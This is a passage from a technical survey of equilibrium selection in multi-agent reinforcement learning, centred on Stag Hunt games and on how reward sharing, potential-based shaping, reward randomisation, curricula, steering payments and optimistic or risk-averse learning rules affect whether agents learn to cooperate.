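Joint hunting is the best outcome for both players in a Stag Hunt, so a prosocial agent risks little with a partner that learns. It risks more with a partner that never learns to hunt. Suppose joint hunting gives each player 4, joint foraging gives each player 1, and a mismatch gives the hunter 0 and the forager 3. The pair's total is then 3 from a mismatch and 2 from joint foraging, so an agent that values both players' rewards equally will hunt beside a permanent forager and receive nothing itself. Peysakhovich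 and Lerer therefore advise playing selfishly when the partner is not adaptive enough.

In other games, even a partner that learns has no reason to stop exploiting a prosocial agent. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone clears waste from a river, and clearing waste earns no reward. When Kong and colleagues placed one agent that maximised the group's reward among three selfish learners, that agent did all the cleaning and earned nothing. A LASE agent in the same position raised the group's reward by about as much as the group-maximising agent had. Its gifts induced one of the selfish agents to clean, and the LASE agent also earned a reward itself.

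In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) found a similar inequality among agents that all had social preferences. The configurations with the highest total reward often left one agent with almost nothing. Reward sharing normally requires an agent to see its partner's rewards, but these agents instead learned to predict their own rewards and applied the prediction to what they saw their partners do. In three social dilemmas, including a version of Cleanup, the best of these agents earned more total reward than ordinary PPO agents. The same approach might work in a symmetric Stag Hunt, but an agent that has rarely caught a stag would have little experience for estimating its partner's reward from the catch.

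Sharing can also reward unintended behaviour. Tang and colleagues tested reward sharing in a simplified version of Agar.io, an online game in which cells grow by eating smaller ones. Two learning agents could surround computer-controlled cells together, but the larger agent could also eat the smaller one. When agents lost points for losing mass, sharing raised the average reward from 1.1 to 3.8 and made cooperative catches more than four times as frequent. Without this penalty, the smaller agent learned to wait in a corner until its partner ate it, since this increased the shared reward. Cooperative catches were almost as rare as without sharing, and the average reward was 4.6, compared with 3.6 for selfish agents and 8.9 for the best method they tested.

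### Noisier rewards and new situations

Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that sharing rewards can slow learning when an agent has little effect on its partner, because the partner's reward then mostly adds variance. For example, suppose N agents with independent, equally noisy rewards each receive the average. Each agent's own contribution shrinks to 1/N of its former size, but the noise shrinks only to 1/√N, so the agent needs about N times as much experience to detect the effect of its own actions.

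*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to work in organisations of up to nine agents. All the agents learned from one collective reward, and the training did not estimate how much each had contributed. The paper lists this among the causes of its noisy policy gradients, along with very long tasks and a wide mix of environments. The organisations still improved with training, but the method needed large batches.

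The same model became less likely to choose stag in a Stag Hunt that was not part of its training. Eight agents played three rounds. The hunt succeeded if at least six of them chose stag, while choosing hare guaranteed four tokens. During training, the share choosing stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of successful rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47. In their written reasoning, the agents mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff more often, but they did not mention self-interest more often.

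This does not contradict the effect of sharing on p*, because the collective reward applied to the training tasks, not the Stag Hunt. It suggests that agents trained on a shared reward may not carry a preference for the stag into a new game. Zarov and colleagues had no comparison model trained on individual rewards, so the decline may have come from another part of the training.

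## Reward shaping that leaves the original game unchanged

Sharing rewards changes the game that agents learn, including its p*. A designer who wants agents to do well in the original game can instead change the rewards only during training. One way is to add terms that cancel out over an episode. Another is to train on altered rewards first, then on the original ones. Both methods end with the original equilibria but may change which one the agents reach.

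### Potential-based shaping

Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced potential-based shaping in 1999 for agents that learn alone. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to each state. (It has nothing to do with the potential of a potential game.) Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

dΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where d is the agent's discount factor. An agent therefore gets a bonus for reaching a state with a higher potential and pays it back on leaving for a lower one.

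The extra reward on step k counts for d^k of its face value, so it contributes d^(k+1)Φ(s_(k+1)) − d^kΦ(s_k). The first part cancels against the second part of the next step's contribution. After T steps, all that remains is

d^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

The first term vanishes if the final state has a potential of zero. It also vanishes if the game never ends, provided Φ is bounded and d is below 1. In both cases, the shaping lowers the agent's return by Φ(s_0), which depends only on where the episode started.

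Devlin and Kudenko (2011) extended this result to several agents in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, shaping lowers the return of each of an agent's own policies by the same amount, so its best reply does not change. The Nash equilibria are therefore the same however many agents receive the shaping.

The same argument applies to risk dominance. Since h, c, m and g all fall by Φ(s_0), the deviation losses h − c and m − g don't change, and neither does p*. Potential-based shaping therefore can't make stag risk-dominant if forage was risk-dominant in the original game.

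Suppose the earlier six-step hunt has no discounting. If lone hunters persist, joint hunting yields 10, foraging yields 6 and hunting alone yields 0, so p* is 0.6. The potential is the number of joint steps completed so far, and it returns to zero when the hunt ends. Two hunters each get a bonus of 1 on each of the first five steps and lose 5 on the last. If one of them leaves after three steps, both lose the 3 points they had gained. Because the bonuses always cancel by the end of the hunt, they don't change any plan's total payoff.

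If the designer forgets to reset the potential when the hunters catch the stag, the hunters keep 6 points. This changes the original game by raising the payoff for joint hunting to 16, which lowers p* to 0.375 and makes stag risk-dominant.

*SAT-MARL* (2020) notes that the guarantee also requires the shaping and the learning algorithm to use the same discount factor, although its own experiments mostly combined undiscounted shaping with a learner that used 0.95. In the six-step hunt, this mismatch would leave joint hunters with an extra 0.66 points and lower p* from 0.68 to 0.63. *SAT-MARL* found that the mismatch made little practical difference in its own task.

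*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that any reward shaping that is not potential-based changes the equilibria of at least one game. Garrido-Merchán adds that each agent's potential must depend on the state and not on what the other agents do, which rules out reward sharing.

A weaker guarantee may preserve the equilibria without preserving p*. *ARMS* (2026) presents a shaping method for deterministic environments that preserves only the order in which an agent ranks possible courses of play. This keeps the agent's best replies the same but allows the deviation losses to change. In the 2/1/g matrix, raising g from −6 to 0.5 leaves the order of the payoffs and both pure equilibria intact, but it lowers p* from 7/8 to 1/3, which reverses risk dominance.

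### How shaping changes the equilibrium that learners reach

Devlin and Kudenko tested potential-based shaping on a game adapted from one by Craig Boutilier. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, with a payoff of 9, and a risky branch. On the risky branch, each agent picks one of two actions, and the payoff is 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. The game poses a problem similar to a Stag Hunt, since the risky branch is the better choice only if the agents match more than 95% of the time. It differs from a Stag Hunt in that only one agent chooses the branch and there are two ways to match.

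The agents used Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for each action in each state. Each version of the experiment had 100 runs of 100,000 episodes:

- Without shaping, the agents learned to take the risky branch and match 72% of the time.
- With a potential that rose along the path to a match, they did so 100% of the time.
- With a potential that rose along the path to a mismatch, they never did. They settled on the safe branch, and did so after about 10,000 episodes, compared with 29,000 for unshaped agents to converge.

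The bad potential never led agents to settle on mismatching, because a mismatch is not an equilibrium. In another version, Devlin and Kudenko gave agents rewards of 5, 10 and 30 for entering the states on the path to a mismatch, without taking anything back. A mismatch then earned more than a match, and the agents learned to mismatch.

Shaping had this effect without changing the game because it works like changing the agents' initial value estimates. Devlin and Kudenko proved that, given the same experience, a shaped Q-learner makes the same choices as an unshaped one whose value estimates for each state s start higher by Φ(s). Raising a state's estimates this way doesn't favour any action within that state, but it makes the actions that lead to it look better. In the coordination game, a good potential probably keeps the first agent returning to the risky branch after a few mismatches,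 which gives both agents time to learn to match.

In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko later studied potentials that change during training. According to *SAT-MARL*, the guarantees still hold, so a designer could adjust the potential as the agents improve.

Much less of this applies to policy gradient methods. From any state s onwards, shaping lowers the agent's return by Φ(s) whichever action it takes, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged. A simple method such as REINFORCE therefore has the same expected update with or without shaping, although the amount of noise may differ. PPO also relies on a learned estimate of each state's value, which can be badly wrong early on, so shaping can influence it for a while. In a one-shot matrix game, shaping only adds a constant to all four payoffs, so it can't enlarge stag's basin of attraction in the gradient model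 used earlier.

### Reward randomisation

A designer who is willing to change the game for part of training has more options. Tang and colleagues proposed one called reward randomisation, which works as follows:

1. Write the reward as a weighted sum of a few features, such as "caught the monster together" or "ate an apple", and draw N random sets of weights.
2. Train a separate pair of agents with policy gradient on each set.
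3. Play every pair in the original game and keep the pair that earns the most.
4. Fine-tune this pair in the original game. When the algorithm also learns a value estimate, as PPO does, train only that estimate at first, because it still reflects the altered rewards.

Their Theorem 2 covers the one-shot Stag Hunt. If all four training payoffs are random numbers between −1 and 1, and the agents' starting probabilities of hunting are random too, the theorem says that N runs find the stag equilibrium with probability at least

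1 − 0.6^N.

The probability is 40% for one run, 92% for five and 99.4% for ten. The original payoffs don't appear in the formula because the agents never train on them. Ordinary policy gradient would need the roughly 5,200 restarts calculated earlier if the payoff for hunting alone is −100.

The figure of 0.6 is slightly too optimistic. The random games fall into four equally likely types. In the first, hunting is better whatever the partner does, so both agents learn to hunt. In the second, foraging is always better. In the third, agents want to match, and by symmetry half of these pairs end up hunting. In the fourth, agents want to do the opposite of their partner, so one ends up hunting and the other foraging. The chance that both hunt is therefore 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8 per run, which makes the chance of failure 0.625. The proof counts a pair as successful if both agents start by moving towards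 hunting, but some pairs of the fourth type do this and then split. Ten runs still succeed 99.1% of the time, so the correction hardly affects the case for the method.

Tang and colleagues also tried a ten-round version in which each agent got 4 points for joint hunting, 3 for foraging beside a hunter and 1 for joint foraging, and lost 50 for hunting alone. Agents trained on these payoffs always foraged and earned 20 points per pair. Agents trained on a game that gave points only for joint hunting (4 each) earned 74.8 in the original game, out of a possible 80. Those trained on a game that rewarded only mismatches scored −470, which is why the method needs its evaluation step.

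The pair that earned 74.8 also had to be very reliable. In the original game p* is 51/52, so an agent should stop hunting if its partner forages more than 1.9% of the time. A mismatch earns the pair 55 points less than joint hunting, so its 5.2-point shortfall corresponds to a mismatch in about 1% of rounds. Each agent therefore foraged about 0.5% of the time, which is just reliable enough for hunting to remain the better choice. A pair that hunted only 97% of the time would start to drift back to foraging once fine-tuning began.

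### Results in Monster-Hunt, Escalation and Agar.io

In Monster-Hunt, the original reward weights are 5 for a joint catch, 2 for an apple and −2 for meeting the monster alone. The most useful altered games gave no reward for apples and either zero or a positive reward for meeting the monster alone. Untrained agents in these games have no reason to avoid the monster, so they get much more practice at reaching it.

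With weights of 5, 0 and 2, pairs often learned only to wait in a corner, but occasionally one learned the better strategy of chasing the monster together. After fine-tuning, the full method always found it, in three repetitions of the experiment. None of the six baselines earned as much:

- ordinary policy gradient
- policy gradient on a shared reward
- as many parallel runs as reward randomisation used, but all in the original game
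- a bonus for rarely seen observations
- MAVEN, the group exploration method mentioned earlier
- DIAYN, which first trains a set of policies to behave as differently as possible and then fine-tunes the best pair

The parallel runs are the most informative comparison because they show that the improvement did not come just from training more pairs and picking the best one.

In Escalation, removing the penalty for a broken streak was enough for agents to learn the best-paying strategy. They trained with a reward of 1 per joint step, and the strategy needed no fine-tuning. In the original game, the agents must still be reliable, because on the last step of an unbroken 50-step streak, continuing is worthwhile only if the partner continues with probability above 0.98.

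Results in the simplified Agar.io game are more mixed. The table shows average reward and the number of cooperative catches per episode, first when agents lose points for losing mass and then when they don't. RND, the exploration baseline, rewards agents for reaching unfamiliar situations.

| Method | Reward, with penalty | Joint catches | Reward, no penalty | Joint catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
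| PPO in the original game | 1.08 | 0.48 | 3.55 | 0.03 |
| RND | 2.79 | 1.35 | 3.19 | 0.04 |
| Best of several parallel runs | 3.82 | 1.94 | 3.35 | 0.01 |
| Reward randomisation, before fine-tuning | 3.84 | 2.20 | 5.97 | 1.60 |
| Reward randomisation, after fine-tuning | 4.34 | 2.03 | 8.91 | 2.04 |

Only reward randomisation led to cooperation without the penalty, but with it, choosing the best of several ordinary runs did almost as well as reward randomisation before fine-tuning. Part of the 8.91, though, comes from behaviour that has little to do with hunting: the agents took turns splitting into smaller cells and letting each other eat some of them, which earned points for the eater at no loss to the other agent.

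Reward randomisation also requires that the reward have only a few adjustable parts and that the designer can tell which outcome is best. Tang and colleagues tried to avoid training many separate pairs by training a single policy that takes the reward weights as input. Training was unstable, and the policy behaved almost the same whatever the weights were.

### A curriculum that begins without plants

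Yasir and colleagues used a simpler temporary change to the rewards in the three versions of their grid-world hunt where independent PPO agents had learned to forage. For the first 500 iterations, plants were worth nothing and agents lost 0.5 points on every step. For the next 500, the agents trained in the original game, where plants were worth 2 points and there was no step penalty. The agents that had learned to forage without this curriculum had also trained for 1,000 iterations.

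The step penalty gives agents another reason to go for the stag, since avoiding it for three steps loses an agent more reward than meeting it alone once. The penalty adds up to more in a longer episode, so it does not cancel out as potential-based shaping does, and Yasir and colleagues had to remove it to restore the original game. They did not test the two changes separately.

Agents in all three versions learned to hunt in the first stage and kept hunting in the second. Their combined rewards stayed well above the 4 points a pair can earn by foraging.

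In the second stage, the agents played the original game for 2 million steps, and either could have gone back to the plants. If foraging had been the better reply to a partner that hunts, learning should have moved the agents towards it. This didn't happen because, according to the payoff matrices, an agent that switched to foraging while its partner kept hunting would have lost about 13, 9 or 6 points in the three versions. The stag equilibrium is therefore stable for these learners, since small changes in behaviour earn them less.

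Agents could also keep hunting in a game where forage is risk-dominant, as long as each partner hunted more often than p*, but they could tolerate less foraging from their partners. In Yasir and colleagues' matrices, p* is between 0.10 and 0.19, so hunting remains worthwhile even if the partner uses its foraging policy in four episodes out of five. In the ten-round game above, hunting remains worthwhile only if the partner forages in at most one round out of 52. A curriculum is therefore much more likely to have a lasting effect in Yasir and colleagues' game, where the agents' main difficulty was learning to hunt.

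### Temporary payments

An outside party can also give agents extra rewards for hunting the stag until they no longer need them. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) calls this steering. A mediator watches the agents learn and adds non-negative rewards to guide them toward a chosen outcome, while trying to keep the total added reward low.

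In their Stag Hunt, joint hunting pays 5, joint foraging pays 2, and a mismatch pays 4 to the forager and nothing to the hunter. The deviation losses are 1 and 2, so p* is 2/3 and forage is risk-dominant. If the partner hunts with probability q, hunting pays 5q and foraging pays 2 + 2q. A payment for hunting therefore has to exceed

2 − 3q

to make it the better choice. That is 2 when the partner never hunts and 0.5 when it hunts half the time. Once q passes 2/3, the agent needs no payment at all, and the mediator can stop.

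Huang and colleagues trained a neural network to set the payments, using simulated agents that learned by natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update. With these payments, the agents learned to hunt from starting points that otherwise led to foraging. In a harder test, the mediator had no information about the agents' learning rates, which averaged either 0.7 or 1.0. Success meant that the pair's combined reward was within 0.01 of the maximum of 10 after 500 learning steps.

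| Payment strategy | Success, slower learners | Total cost | Success, faster learners | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for slower learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Designed for faster learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Estimates the speed while paying | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

These payments are small. A pair that hunts earns 6 points more per play than a pair that forages, so even a total of 10.6 points is less than the extra reward from two plays. The payments should also have a lasting effect, because agents that meet the success criterion hunt at least 99.8% of the time, far above p*. However, the payments must be large enough. Using the strategy designed for faster learners on slower ones saved 3 points but usually failed to bring them close enough to the best outcome.

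Huang and colleagues also steered PPO agents in a 3×3 grid world. The stag and the hares are in opposite corners, each two moves from both agents' starting squares. When either agent reaches one of these corners, both return to the start. The rewards are those of the matrix game divided by 20. Because both options take the same time, p* really is 2/3 here, which is unusual for a grid world. The agents learned to go for hares without payments and to catch the stag with them. The mediator saw the agents' recent behavior but not their policies. Huang and colleagues don't report the total cost for this experiment or whether the agents kept hunting the stag after the payments stopped.

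The low costs depend on knowing roughly how the agents learn. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) assume only that each agent has vanishing regret, meaning that in the long run its average reward is at least as high as the best single strategy would have earned in hindsight. They proved that no fixed total budget is then enough to steer the agents. Over T rounds, such an agent may pass up a total gain that grows more slowly than T, so it can ignore any fixed sum if the game goes on long enough.

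The average payment per round can still shrink to zero. The mediator promises each player a small bonus for the target action, plus compensation whenever the other player deviates. In the 2/1/g matrix with g = −6, a lone hunter would receive 7 points and the bonus, which makes hunting better whatever the partner does. Once both players hunt, the mediator pays only the bonus, which can be small if the game is long. Zhang, Farina and colleagues proved that in one-shot games played repeatedly, the average payment and the distance from the target both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds. Cutting both to a tenth therefore takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

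Steering is harder in games with several moves if the mediator sees only what happened and not what the players would have done in other situations. The proven rate drops to T^(−1/8), and the largest single payment has to grow with the length of the game. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) removes the requirement that the mediator know the players' payoffs. Its mediator learns the payoffs from the players' responses to payments, then calculates the best equilibrium and steers towards it. Average payments still vanish, at a rate of about T^(−1/8), but players must keep separate learning records for each situation that the mediator announces, which independent PPO agents don't normally do.

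## Learning rules that select the stag, and how they fare with new partners

Curricula and payments change what agents earn during training. A designer can also keep the rewards fixed and change how agents learn from them. Some learning rules favour the stag even where foraging is risk-dominant, while others make agents more cautious, so they choose the hare. But agents that train together may later have to work with new partners, and an agent that has learned to hunt the stag does badly when its partner forages.

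### Content and discontent agents

Log-linear learners spend most of their time at the risk-dominant equilibrium of a symmetric Stag Hunt. In *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, Marden, Young and Pao (2011) designed a rule that favours the highest total payoff instead. The agents don't communicate, and each responds only to its own payoffs.

Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and every agent is either content or discontent. A small number ε controls how often agents experiment:

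- A discontent agent picks an action at random.
- A content agent repeats its last action, except that with probability ε^k it tries another one. The constant k is at least the number of agents, so experiments are very rare.
- A content agent stays content if its action and payoff haven't changed. In all other cases, an agent becomes content with probability ε^(1 − payoff) and otherwise becomes discontent.

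In Aumann's game with all payoffs divided by 10, joint hunting pays each agent 0.9, joint foraging pays each 0.7, and a mismatch pays the forager 0.8 and the hunter nothing. Since p* is 7/8, forage is strongly risk-dominant. If two discontent agents both happen to hunt, they become content together with probability ε^0.1 × ε^0.1 = ε^0.2. If both forage, the probability is ε^0.6, which is much smaller.

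Both outcomes are equally hard to leave. A single experiment, which has a probability of about ε^k, also changes the partner's payoff and usually leaves both agents discontent. The pair therefore spends about ε^(−0.4) times as long hunting as foraging, and this ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks. By the same reasoning, the stochastically stable outcome is the one with the highest total payoff, which in a Stag Hunt is always joint hunting. Risk dominance has no effect because an agent's probability of experimenting doesn't depend on how much it stands to lose.

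But the rule is slow. At ε = 0.001, the ratio is only about 16, and a content agent experiments at most once in a million steps.

Marden and colleagues' result also requires "generic" payoffs, which rules out coincidental ties such as the one in the 2/1/g matrix, where a forager gets 1 whatever the partner does. If one of two foragers tries hunting, the other's payoff doesn't change and it stays content, so the first almost always returns to foraging. But if one of two hunters tries foraging, both become discontent. This makes joint foraging harder to leave than joint hunting, and a calculation of the transition probabilities shows that the rule selects foraging at every value of g.

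Zhang and colleagues' version of the rule avoids this problem because any change in the joint action can unsettle a content agent. This version requires agents to observe what their partners do. In the researchers' two-stage hunt, agents learned to hunt the stag under this rule and hares under log-linear learning.

### Optimistic learning

An optimistic learner gives little weight to low rewards because they may reflect a partner's mistake. Hysteretic Q-learning changes its value estimates less when an outcome is worse than expected than when it is better. Lenient learning ignores many low rewards at first and fewer as training continues. Pareto Actor-Critic, by Filippos Christianos and colleagues, is for games in which the same outcome is best for every agent. It updates each agent's policy as if the others will act to reach that outcome.

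We can work out how much optimism lowers the critical belief for a hysteretic learner in the 2/1/g matrix. Suppose its step after a bad surprise is a fraction b of its step after a good one. Its estimate of the value of hunting settles where the upward and downward steps balance, and it prefers hunting when its partner hunts with probability above

bp* / (bp* + 1 − p*).

With g = −6 and b = 0.1, this threshold is 0.41, compared with 0.875 for an ordinary learner. The agent therefore hunts when its partner hunts half the time.

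Optimism might also help when the stag is hard to catch. In Yasir and colleagues' grid world, the threshold p* is about 12%, but an untrained partner is on the stag's square only about 4% of the time. With b = 0.1, the threshold falls to about 1.3%, so a hysteretic learner should prefer the stag to the plants from the start. This prediction would be easy to test.

The drawback is that an optimistic agent can keep hunting when foraging would earn more. At g = −6, a partner who hunts 45% of the time is above the optimistic threshold, but hunting with that partner earns −2.4 on average, while foraging earns 1.

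*The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) says that optimistic methods discover cooperation well but lose it when partners stay unpredictable. The paper did not test this, since the only other algorithm in its experiments was ordinary PPO. The claim is plausible for lenient learning, because an agent whose leniency has faded needs its partner to hunt more often than p*. It is less plausible for a hysteretic learner with fixed step sizes, which tolerates more foraging from its partner than an ordinary learner does.

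### Anticipating how the partner learns

An agent's behaviour also affects what its partner learns. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents that account for this reach the stag more often. The agents used Meta-MAPG, a method in which an agent looks ahead through several of its own and its partner's learning updates and adjusts its current policy to earn more after them. The method adds two terms to the ordinary policy gradient. The own-learning term reflects how the agent's current policy affects its own later updates, and the peer-learning term reflects how that policy affects its partner's.

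A simplified version with one look-ahead step shows why the peer-learning term favours the stag. Let the agent hunt with probability x and its partner with probability q, and let η be the size of the partner's next step. In a symmetric Stag Hunt, the direction of the agent's update then depends on the sign of

(q − p*) + ηq²(1 − q)²[x(h − g) + (1 − x)(c − m)].

The first part is the ordinary comparison with the critical belief. The second part is never negative, because an agent that hunts more makes hunting more attractive to its partner and then benefits from the partner's hunting. In the 2/1/g matrix with g = −6, when both agents hunt half the time, the first part is −0.375 and the second is η/4, so the agent moves towards hunting if η is above 1.5. If both hunt only 10% of the time, the second part shrinks to about 0.006η. It can therefore turn undecided pairs towards hunting, but it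 does little for pairs that already forage nearly all the time.

Shcherbinin and colleagues started pairs of agents from a 21-by-21 grid of hunting probabilities. Ordinary policy gradient led to the stag from 27.0% of the starting points, and Meta-MAPG from 42.6%. The gains were concentrated along the boundary between the two basins of attraction, and every starting point that led to the stag under ordinary policy gradient also did so under Meta-MAPG.

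The paper doesn't give the payoffs of this Stag Hunt, so we can't calculate p*, but we can estimate it from the 27% share. The gradient model used earlier for Tang and colleagues' games gives a p* of about 0.63. Shcherbinin and colleagues' agents control their hunting probability through a logistic function, which slows learning near 0 and 1, and a model that includes this gives about 0.69. Forage is risk-dominant on either estimate. In the first model, raising the share from 27% to 42.6% has the same effect as lowering p* from 0.63 to 0.54, so most starting points would still lead to foraging.

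To find out which term was responsible, they tested each one separately on 100 random starts:

| Learning rule | Runs that reached the stag |
|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 27% |
| With the own-learning term | 27% |
| With the peer-learning term | 42% |
| With both terms | 42% |

The peer-learning term accounts for the entire gain. Larger updates do not explain it, since ordinary policy gradient with its learning rate raised to match still reached the stag from only 27.2% of starting points. Increasing the correction's weight to five times the ordinary gradient's raised the share of starting points that led to the stag to 62.8%.

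If the correction stays on, agents could in theory settle slightly away from any equilibrium of the original game, because the peer-learning term, unlike the own-learning term, need not vanish at a Nash equilibrium. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore propose using the correction early in training and then fading it out. They proved that a pair close enough to a stable equilibrium will then converge to it.

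Fading the correction out made almost no difference. Out of 80 runs, 34 reached the stag with the fade-out and 33 with a constant correction, compared with 25 for ordinary policy gradient. The fade-out probably adds little because, in a Stag Hunt, the correction disappears anyway as both agents approach always hunting, since q²(1 − q)² in the formula above goes to zero.

This works only if the agent has a good model of how its partner learns. LOLA, an earlier method with a similar correction, reached the stag equilibrium in only about half of Shi and colleagues' runs, even though neither equilibrium was risk-dominant in their game. The correction may have been too weak to redirect pairs that started far from the boundary.

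Tests with neural networks were not encouraging. One test used a layout of the cooking game Overcooked in which neither cook can make soup alone. Agents with the peer-learning term averaged 4.77 points over 25 runs and ordinary PPO agents averaged 3.10, but one run that scored 117 accounts for nearly all of the first average. Ordinary PPO had more successful runs, with four scoring at least 3 points. None of the 25 runs with a fade-out succeeded, and the correction had no clear benefit in four other tasks.

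### Aversion to risk

An agent that dislikes variation in its reward has a critical belief above p*, because the reward for hunting usually depends more on the partner.

Slumbers, Mguni and colleagues (2022) model risk aversion in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems* by subtracting from an agent's expected payoff a multiple γ of the variance that its partner's behaviour causes. In the 2/1/g matrix with g = 0, neither hunting nor foraging is risk-dominant, so a risk-neutral agent choosing between always hunting and always foraging should hunt only if its partner does so with probability above 0.5. This threshold rises to 0.55 when γ is 0.1 and to 0.81 when γ is 1.

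They tested the idea on a version of Peysakhovich and Lerer's Markov Stag Hunt, using PSRO, which trains each new policy in its population against a mixture of the earlier ones. The versions differed in how they chose the mixture, and the risk-averse version also penalised variance. These are the average counts for four of the methods:

| Method | Stags caught | Times mauled by the stag | Plants gathered |
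|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 28.8 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| PSRO, equal mixture | 25.8 | 6.8 | 1.2 |
| PSRO, Nash equilibrium mixture | 28.1 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| PSRO, risk-averse | 0.5 | 5.7 | 19.9 |

Two other PSRO versions also hunted, so only the risk-averse agents gathered plants. The stag chases agents in this game, which probably made hunting easier to learn, as in Yasir and colleagues' experiments.

The stag mauled the gatherers more often than it mauled most of the hunters, although Slumbers and colleagues call gathering the safe, risk-dominant solution. At Peysakhovich and Lerer's original rewards of 5 for a stag and 1 for a plant, hunting with the Nash version would also earn about 142 points before penalties, compared with about 22 for gathering. Whether gathering is risk-dominant depends on how much a hunter would lose when paired with a gatherer, which these counts don't show.

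Risk aversion also led agents to hunt hares in Gonzales and colleagues' grid world, where stage payoffs of 4, 2 and 0 leave stag and hare exactly tied on risk dominance. Pairs that settled on stags earned a combined return of about 60 per episode, and pairs that settled on hares earned about 20.

The gap is larger than the payoffs alone would produce, since two stags pay only twice as much as two hares. The hare pairs also seem to have met less often, even though the hares were closer to where the agents started. If every meeting was a match, the hare pairs met about 5 times per episode and the stag pairs about 7.5 times.

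Gonzales and colleagues are inconsistent about which agents were risk-averse. Under their definition, agents are nearly risk-neutral when the parameter τ is close to 0 and become more risk-averse as τ rises. Yet they call the low-τ agents in their experiments more risk-averse. Those with τ of 0.05 or less settled on hares, while those with τ of 0.5 or more settled on stags. The experiments probably used the inverse of the parameter in the definition. If so, and if rewards were divided by 4 as the settings suggest, the critical belief would be 0.73 at τ = 0.5 and almost 1 at τ = 0.05. These values fit the results, whereas the printed definition would put the critical belief within 0.01 of 1/2 at τ = 0.05.

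### Aversion to noisy updates

Ganguly and colleagues accept that penalising variation in rewards makes hunting less likely. They propose making agents cautious about what they learn from a noisy partner instead. Their method, RATTL, keeps a running estimate p̂ of how often the partner hunts and multiplies the updates that follow the agent's own hunts by

1 / (1 + βp̂(1 − p̂)).

When β is 1, this reduces updates by up to 20%, with the largest reduction when the partner is least predictable. Updates after foraging don't change.

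They argue that this lowers the critical belief, p*. In their Stag Hunt, joint hunting yields 5, foraging yields 2 and hunting alone yields −5, so p* is normally 7/10. At β = 1, their formula lowers it to 0.68, although their table lists 0.58.

The baseline, the reference level that policy gradient methods subtract from each reward, determines whether the threshold moves. Suppose the baseline equals the agent's current average reward, and hunting earns D more than foraging on average. If the agent hunts with probability x, hunting averages (1 − x)D above the baseline and foraging averages xD below it. Shrinking the first number slows learning, but both still push the agent towards hunting whenever D is positive, so the threshold stays at 0.7.

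RATTL can help if the baseline adjusts slowly. After a long run of successful hunts, the baseline may still be near 5 when the partner becomes less reliable. Both actions then tend to return less than the baseline, and RATTL reduces only the shortfall from hunting, which lowers the threshold to about 0.63. If the baseline is as low as 0, the threshold rises to about 0.74. RATTL might therefore help a pair keep hunting while one partner is less reliable, but it should make it harder for agents with a poor record to start hunting.

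Ganguly and colleagues trained RATTL with PPO for 3,000 episodes. Agents with β = 1 hunted more than 92% of the time even with a very noisy partner. Ordinary PPO agents hunted about 63% of the time in the main experiment. Agents with β = −1, which amplifies the updates from hunting, hunted only about 10% of the time.

A second comparison seems to contradict this. When the partner's behaviour was 40% noise, hunting fell to about 50% among agents with β of 1 or 2 but stayed above 90% among risk-neutral agents. The paper calls β = 1 "risk-seeking" in the first experiment and "risk-averse" in the second. The results are compatible if the second experiment penalised variation in rewards instead of reducing updates, which would fit the paper's discussion of that experiment.

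More hunting was not necessarily better in the first experiment, because the partner drew a new random strategy at every step instead of learning. If the partner was equally likely to hunt or forage, hunting earned 0 on average and foraging earned 2. An agent that hunted 92% of the time would then have learned the worse response.

### When the partner changes

An agent that has learned to hunt may meet a partner it did not train with. If it has to choose once and can't tell what the partner will do, hunting is worthwhile only if more than a share p* of possible partners hunt. The critical belief p* therefore still matters after training, even when the learning rule keeps it from affecting which equilibrium the agents reach.

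Slumbers and colleagues paired their Nash population with their risk-averse population for 1,000 episodes. The Nash agents kept trying to hunt while their partners gathered plants, and the stag mauled them many times. The Nash agents had learned a nearly ideal strategy for playing with each other, but it did badly with agents that had learned the other equilibrium.

Gonzales and colleagues paired agents with partners that made mistakes. On each step, the partner had some probability of taking a fixed action, such as moving in one direction, instead of following its trained policy. Agents that had learned to hunt hares kept most of their original return, while agents that had learned to hunt stags lost a large share of theirs.

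But the stag agents started with much higher returns. A stag pair with an original return of 60 must lose more than two thirds of it before it does worse than a hare pair that keeps its full return of 20. Comparing only the share of return each pair keeps would favour the hare policy well before that point. The test also disrupts the partner's movements rather than its choice between stag and hare, so it is a better guide to clumsy partners than to partners who prefer hares.

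They tested unfamiliar partners only in Overcooked. In nearly all pairings, agents trained with risk aversion earned at least as much as partners trained by a Nash-based method, and sometimes two to three times as much. Both agents receive the same reward for each delivery, however, so the difference must come from the extra rewards for intermediate steps such as picking up a plate. The higher earnings show that the risk-averse agents did more of these steps, but not that the pair delivered more soup. The experiment also doesn't test whether agents choose to hunt with an unknown partner, because Overcooked isn't a Stag Hunt.

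Caution helps most where the other agent's mistakes do serious harm. In a driving simulation, Slumbers and colleagues' risk-averse cars waited for oncoming traffic to pass before overtaking. They crashed about 5 times in 50 episodes, compared with at least 38 for the other methods, and earned a higher average reward. In the Stag Hunt, however, the same caution made agents give up a far better outcome that they could reach reliably with their own partners.

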